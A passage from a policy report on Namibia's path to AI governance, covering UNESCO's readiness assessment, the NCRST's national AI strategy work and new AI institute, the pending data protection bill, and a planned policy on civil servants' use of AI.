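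UNESCO's report recommended passing the data protection and cybercrime bills and adding rules specifically for AI, including on transparency and accountability. According to van der Walt's *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*, the report also called for "a national responsible AI institute" and found gaps in policymakers' knowledge of AI. The government had already heard similar advice on data protection from the Windhoek Statement and on an institute from the 2022 task force, but the assessment added evidence for both ideas.

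### From assessment to strategy in Namibia

The NCRST is now leading work on a national AI strategy. It set up a working group with members from different sectors, supported by committees on research, data and skills. The group had already contributed to the readiness assessment, so the people drafting the strategy should know its findings well.

Peters and colleagues, who all work at the NCRST, describe this as a "foundation-first" approach. They point to the national development plan for 2025–2031, which calls for an AI research centre, and to the country's first bachelor's degree in AI, at the Namibia University of Science and Technology. The NCRST is also running UNESCO-funded projects to bring coding and AI into school curricula. These projects address the skills shortage that both the task force and UNESCO had found.

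Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a large grant for processing and selling indigenous food products as a sign of commitment to AI, but don't explain the connection. They also have an interest in presenting their employer's work favourably. But they say plainly that Namibia still has no AI strategy or comprehensive data protection law, and they include finishing both among the next steps.

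The NCRST opened the institute first, on 23 September 2026, and organised it around four gaps identified in the country's own assessment, according to *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026). The institute could help fix the problem of scattered responsibilities if ministries accept its coordinating role.

The data protection bill has moved more slowly. The current version, from 2023, covers manual and automated processing of personal data. CIPIT explains that the bill would give people a remedy against profiling, discriminatory algorithms and misuse of their data, and urges Namibia to pass it quickly. Four years after the Windhoek forum, a Namibian refused a loan by a bank's software would still lack most of the rights that Mutale had in Zambia.

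In October 2026, the cabinet told the information ministry and the prime minister's office to write an internal policy on how civil servants use AI (Shiimi, 2026, *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants*). Such a policy could, for example, forbid officials to paste someone's medical file into a public chatbot. The government could discipline an official who did so anyway, but the patient would still need a data protection law to have a clear remedy.
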